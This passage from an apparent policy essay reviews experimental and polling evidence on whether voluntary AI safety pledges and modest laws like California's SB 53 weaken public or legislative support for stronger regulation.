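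If the programme provides only $2 million of the benefit, the strict rule would add $98 million and a well-informed regulator would adopt it. The company can prevent the rule only if the regulator wrongly believes that the programme does much more, or if the company has some other leverage over the regulator, as when Britain feared losing early access to American models. So if alignment is easy, a modest rule may forestall a stronger one because it has mostly solved the problem, but if alignment is hard, forestalling the stronger rule usually requires the regulator to overestimate how safe the models are.

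### When company action raises support for a law

Some evidence points the other way. In *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, Dana and Nadler (2019) ran two studies on how people respond when companies adopt politically contested practices, such as selling cage-free eggs. They predicted that people might either want a law less, because the companies seem to be dealing with the problem, or want it more, because the companies' action shows there is a problem worth regulating.

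The results favoured the second prediction, at least for some people. Dana and Nadler found that announcing a change in company practice can increase support for legislation, though the effect depends on a person's political orientation. They suggest that legislators could cite companies' endorsements when explaining a bill to the public.

The two sets of experiments conflict less than they seem to. Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring the practice the companies had adopted. Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules that went far beyond the voluntary step, such as a ban on plastic packaging after companies had agreed to use more recycled plastic. Someone could easily think that every farm should have to follow the cage-free standard and that recycling makes a packaging ban unnecessary.

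The Stanford surveys also explained the problem to all respondents before mentioning the companies. Respondents who had just read that bluefin tuna were at very low levels already knew that tuna needed protection, so they could not learn this from a voluntary fishing limit. This design isolates the reassuring effect of a company's promise, but leaves out any attention the promise might bring to a neglected problem. AI safety probably received less attention in July 2023 than it does now.

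If both sets of findings apply to AI, voluntary safety frameworks would make it easier to require safety frameworks by law and harder to pass a licensing system. That is roughly what happened in California, where SB 53 made the companies' voluntary practice a legal duty and legislators dropped the audits. But the veto and the lobbying explain the same result without any change in public opinion, so California is weak evidence that the findings apply to AI.

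### A small nudge beside a carbon tax

Both studies concern companies' own actions, but a modest government rule is closer to a policy nudge, which steers people toward a choice without forcing them. In 2019 three researchers at Carnegie Mellon and Fordham universities published six experiments on whether a green energy nudge reduces support for a carbon tax. The nudge would enroll households in a renewable energy plan unless they opted out. The tax would be $40 per ton of carbon and would cut emissions much more.

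In the first experiments, participants imagined that they were policymakers. One group could adopt the carbon tax or do nothing. The other could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, so nobody had to give up the tax to get the nudge. In later experiments, some people decided on the nudge before they considered the tax, and others decided on the tax first. The team also tested a nudge for retirement saving, first alongside the carbon tax and then alongside a tax-funded expansion of social security.

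| Stronger policy and participants | Support without the nudge, or before it | Support with the nudge, or after it |
|---|---|---|
| Carbon tax, first test | 70% | 55% |
| Carbon tax, repeat | 72% | 63% |
| Carbon tax described as costly, first sample | 46% | 38% |
| Carbon tax described as costly, second sample | 45% | 26% |
| Carbon tax described as costly, with a retirement nudge | 44% | 44% |
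| Carbon tax, by order of decision | 61% | 43% |
| Social security expansion, by order of decision | 59% | 41% |
| Carbon tax, public policy graduates | 76% | 59% |
| Social security expansion, public policy graduates | 64% | 54% |
| Carbon tax, final experiment | 70% | 60% |

Four of the smaller drops were not statistically significant, but the pattern is consistent. Support for the carbon tax fell only when the nudge addressed the same problem. The retirement nudge did not change support for the tax, so people were not simply reluctant to adopt two policies at once. Considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

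The versions in which people decided on the nudge first are the most relevant to AI. More than 80% of those participants adopted the green nudge, so most were deciding on the tax with a weaker measure already in place. A legislature that considers audits after passing a disclosure law is in roughly the same position.

Support for the stronger measure also fell among the 641 policy graduates, more than half of whom said that a current or past job involved public policy. Their training seems to have done little to prevent the drop. On average, they rated the nudges as slightly more effective than the taxes. The researchers think people exaggerate how much a nudge can do because they want to believe in a cheap solution.

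In the final experiment, two messages each removed the effect. Support for the carbon tax was 72% among people who learned, before deciding, that the nudge would have only a small impact on total emissions, compared with 60% among people who considered the nudge first without this information. Support was 73% among people who learned that the government could use the revenue to cut other taxes. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge.

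This suggests that people who want to pass a modest AI rule and then a stronger one can prevent some of the complacency by being honest about the first rule's limits. The Carnegie Endowment's description of SB 53 as a first step helps, but the message in the experiment was more specific. The equivalent would be to tell voters that a disclosure law does not let the state stop the release of a dangerous model, which a governor who has just signed the law has little reason to do.

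Voters may also have less motive to persuade themselves that disclosure is enough with AI. A carbon tax raises the price of fuel and heating for the people answering the survey, whereas an AI audit mainly costs a few large companies. Legislators may have a stronger motive than voters, since a stricter bill could lead to an expensive fight with the industry. Research on climate policy has often found that modest measures reduce support for stronger ones only slightly, so the larger drops in the table may not be typical.

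### The foot-in-the-door effect

The main psychological support for the ratchet claim is the foot-in-the-door effect, in which people who agree to a small request become more likely to agree to a larger one. In a 1966 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser, Californians who had agreed to display a small road safety sign were later more willing to have a large, ugly one on their lawn. By analogy, a legislator who has voted for a disclosure law might be more willing to vote for audits.

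Dickens's evidence for the effect comes from a 1983 meta-analysis by Beaman and colleagues, which combined about fifteen years of experiments. The effect was real but weak on average, and nearly half of the experiments found no effect or one in the opposite direction.

A meta-analysis published a year later, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found a correlation of 0.17 even under the best conditions. If half of all the people in an experiment agree to the large request, that correlation means that about 58.5% of those who first got the small request agree, against 41.5% of the others. That would be a useful advantage in a close vote, but real votes rarely offer the best conditions. The effect also required the request to benefit society, as an AI safety rule presumably would, at least in its supporters' view.

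The same meta-analysis covered the opposite tactic, door-in-the-face, in which someone makes a large request, expecting a refusal, and then makes a smaller one. This resembles the path from SB 1047 to SB 53. The correlation was 0.15, but the tactic worked only if the second request followed quickly. SB 53 became law a year after SB 1047 was vetoed, so the effect probably did little to help it. The foot-in-the-door effect did not depend on the delay, so it fits the slow pace of legislation better.

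Burger (1999), in *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure*, explains why the results vary so much. Agreeing to a small request can change how people see themselves, make them want to be consistent, or commit them to a cause. But pressure can also cause reactance, the urge to resist when somebody seems to be taking away a choice. The outcome depends on which process is strongest. An industry that accepted a light rule and then found legislators asking for more might well react by resisting.

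The experiments are only a loose analogy for politics, because they study one person who answers both requests, while elections change who sits in a legislature. Andrew Gounardes and Scott Wiener wanted strong rules before they voted for weak ones, so their votes did not have to change how they saw themselves. The effect would matter most for a hesitant legislator who voted for a first AI law and was still in office for the second. The Republican leaders who sponsored the Illinois law might be good examples to watch.

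### Nearby experiments on AI

Several experiments have varied what people hear about AI and then measured their views on regulation, but none told people about an existing AI law to see whether they wanted a stronger one. For example, Heinrich and Witko's *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence* varied information about how technology would affect people's jobs.

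The most relevant result on reassurance comes from Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*. They showed a representative sample of 2,142 Americans positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic and reduced their support for regulation. So good news about AI can reduce demand for rules, but these messages were about the technology, not about a rule that made it safer.

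*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) directly varied what participants read about safeguards, though these safeguards were meant to reduce the chance that an AI model would suffer. Members of the public and AI researchers imagined working at a company whose most advanced model appeared to have experiences of its own. Some read that the company had such safeguards, some read that it had none, and the rest read nothing about them. Among the public, about 60% of those told there were no safeguards chose one of the two most opposed answers on a scale of support, compared with 34% of those told nothing and 30% of those told that safeguards existed.

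Learning that safeguards existed therefore made little difference, while learning that they were missing made a big one. Perhaps people assume that a company has some safeguards unless they hear otherwise. If voters think the same way about AI law, passing a modest rule may not reassure them much, because they already assumed one existed. News that the rule did not cover a serious accident could have a larger effect, which would fit the reaction to the Hugging Face breach. This is a guess based on an experiment about a machine's welfare, with roughly 250 members of the public in each group.

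*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment in seven countries to study what sort of AI regulation people prefer. Respondents judged policy packages whose features varied at random. On average, they preferred safety to innovation, government authority to private authority, and international rules to national ones. But Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies to government authority, and people in India and South Africa had no clear preference between the two. These results suggest that people in most of these countries see a voluntary pledge as a poor substitute for a law, but the experiment does not show whether they still want the law once a pledge exists.

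In a 2023 American survey, people who trusted the government were more likely to support both softer and stronger AI regulation, according to *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025). This pattern gives no sign that people see the two as substitutes. The study also found that high trust in AI may reduce support for government intervention. A modest rule could therefore increase support for a stronger one by raising trust in government, or reduce it by raising trust in AI. These are correlations, however, and *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no link between trust in government and support for regulation.

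The missing experiment would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could tell one random group about SB 53, another about SB 53 and what it leaves out, and a third nothing, then ask everyone whether they support licensing, mandatory audits and a halt to development. They would need about 1,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in support from 60% to 55%. Finding enough legislators would be much harder, although the Stanford team showed that officials will answer such surveys.

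### Polls since the first pledges

If modest measures had made the public complacent, concern about AI should have fallen after 2023. The best way to check is with polls that repeat the same question, because a small change in wording can shift answers more than several years of political events. Two American polling series began before the July 2023 pledges. The Pew Research Center asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. Gallup and Bentley University ask whether people trust businesses to use AI responsibly, and whether AI does more harm than good.

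| Share of American adults | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew) | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% |
| Trust businesses some or a lot on AI (Gallup) | – | – | 21% | 23% | 31% |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | – | 40% | 31% | 31% |

Pew's measure of concern jumped between December 2022 and August 2023, as ChatGPT became famous, then fell by two points over two years, which is too small a change to mean much. Gallup's results fit the complacency claim better. Gallup ran its 2023 survey in May, two months before the pledges, and within a year the share who thought AI did more harm than good had fallen by nine points. Trust in businesses rose mostly between 2024 and 2025.

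The pledges probably did not cause this rise. Millions of people started using chatbots in the same period, and many may have found them useful, or at least less frightening than the headlines suggested. Even after the rise, more than two-thirds of Americans had little or no trust in businesses to use AI responsibly. The readings in the table end before SB 53 became law, so they cannot show any effect of the state laws or the White House accord.

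A single poll can roughly measure demand for rules, but it can't show a trend. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reported a YouGov survey for the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, a think tank, less than three weeks after the White House announced the first pledges. Of the voters surveyed, 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate AI, while 56% supported a federal agency to do it and 14% did not. Many respondents had probably heard little or nothing about the pledges when they answered.

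Later polls also show high demand for more government action on AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania found that majorities across the political spectrum thought the government had done too little about AI. This suggests that the public doesn't believe existing rules have dealt with the problem, though people can want the government to do more without wanting anything as strong as licensing.

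Companies' own proposals do not seem to reassure many people either. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* describes a survey of more than 1,600 Americans during a dispute between Anthropic and the US government over a new model. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 43% of respondents said the rules AI companies had proposed for their industry were mainly designed to benefit the companies, 9% said they were mainly designed to protect the public, 15% thought the motives were equally mixed, and 33% did not know enough to judge.

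Verasight also asked whom people trusted more to decide whether a model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government and 14% chose Anthropic, but 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion. People who don't follow such a prominent dispute probably don't know what a state disclosure law like SB 53 requires, so the law is unlikely to cause widespread public complacency. It could still make legislators complacent, but none of these polls surveyed them.

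Even asking the same poll question for many years could not settle whether modest measures reduce demand for stronger ones, because other events also change opinion. If a pledge reduced the share of people who wanted strict rules by five points and a more powerful model raised it by five points in the same year, the poll would show no change. Similarly, any rise in concern after the July 2026 breach would be weak evidence of whether the laws had reassured people beforehand.

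Polls are also better at measuring how many people favour a rule than how much they care about it. A voter may tell a pollster that AI needs strong regulation and then choose a candidate because of taxes or housing costs. If a modest law made the issue seem less urgent, support for strong rules could stay at 70% while the pressure on legislators disappeared. A useful poll would ask people to rank AI against other problems and to say whether they would vote against a representative who opposed a stronger law.

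Comparing states would help a little more. If demand for strong rules fell in California, New York and Illinois after their laws passed but stayed the same in similar states without such laws, that would be decent evidence of complacency. Pollsters would need to ask the same questions before and after each law passed, and survey enough people in each state to detect a change of a few percentage points. They would also need respondents who knew their state had passed a law.
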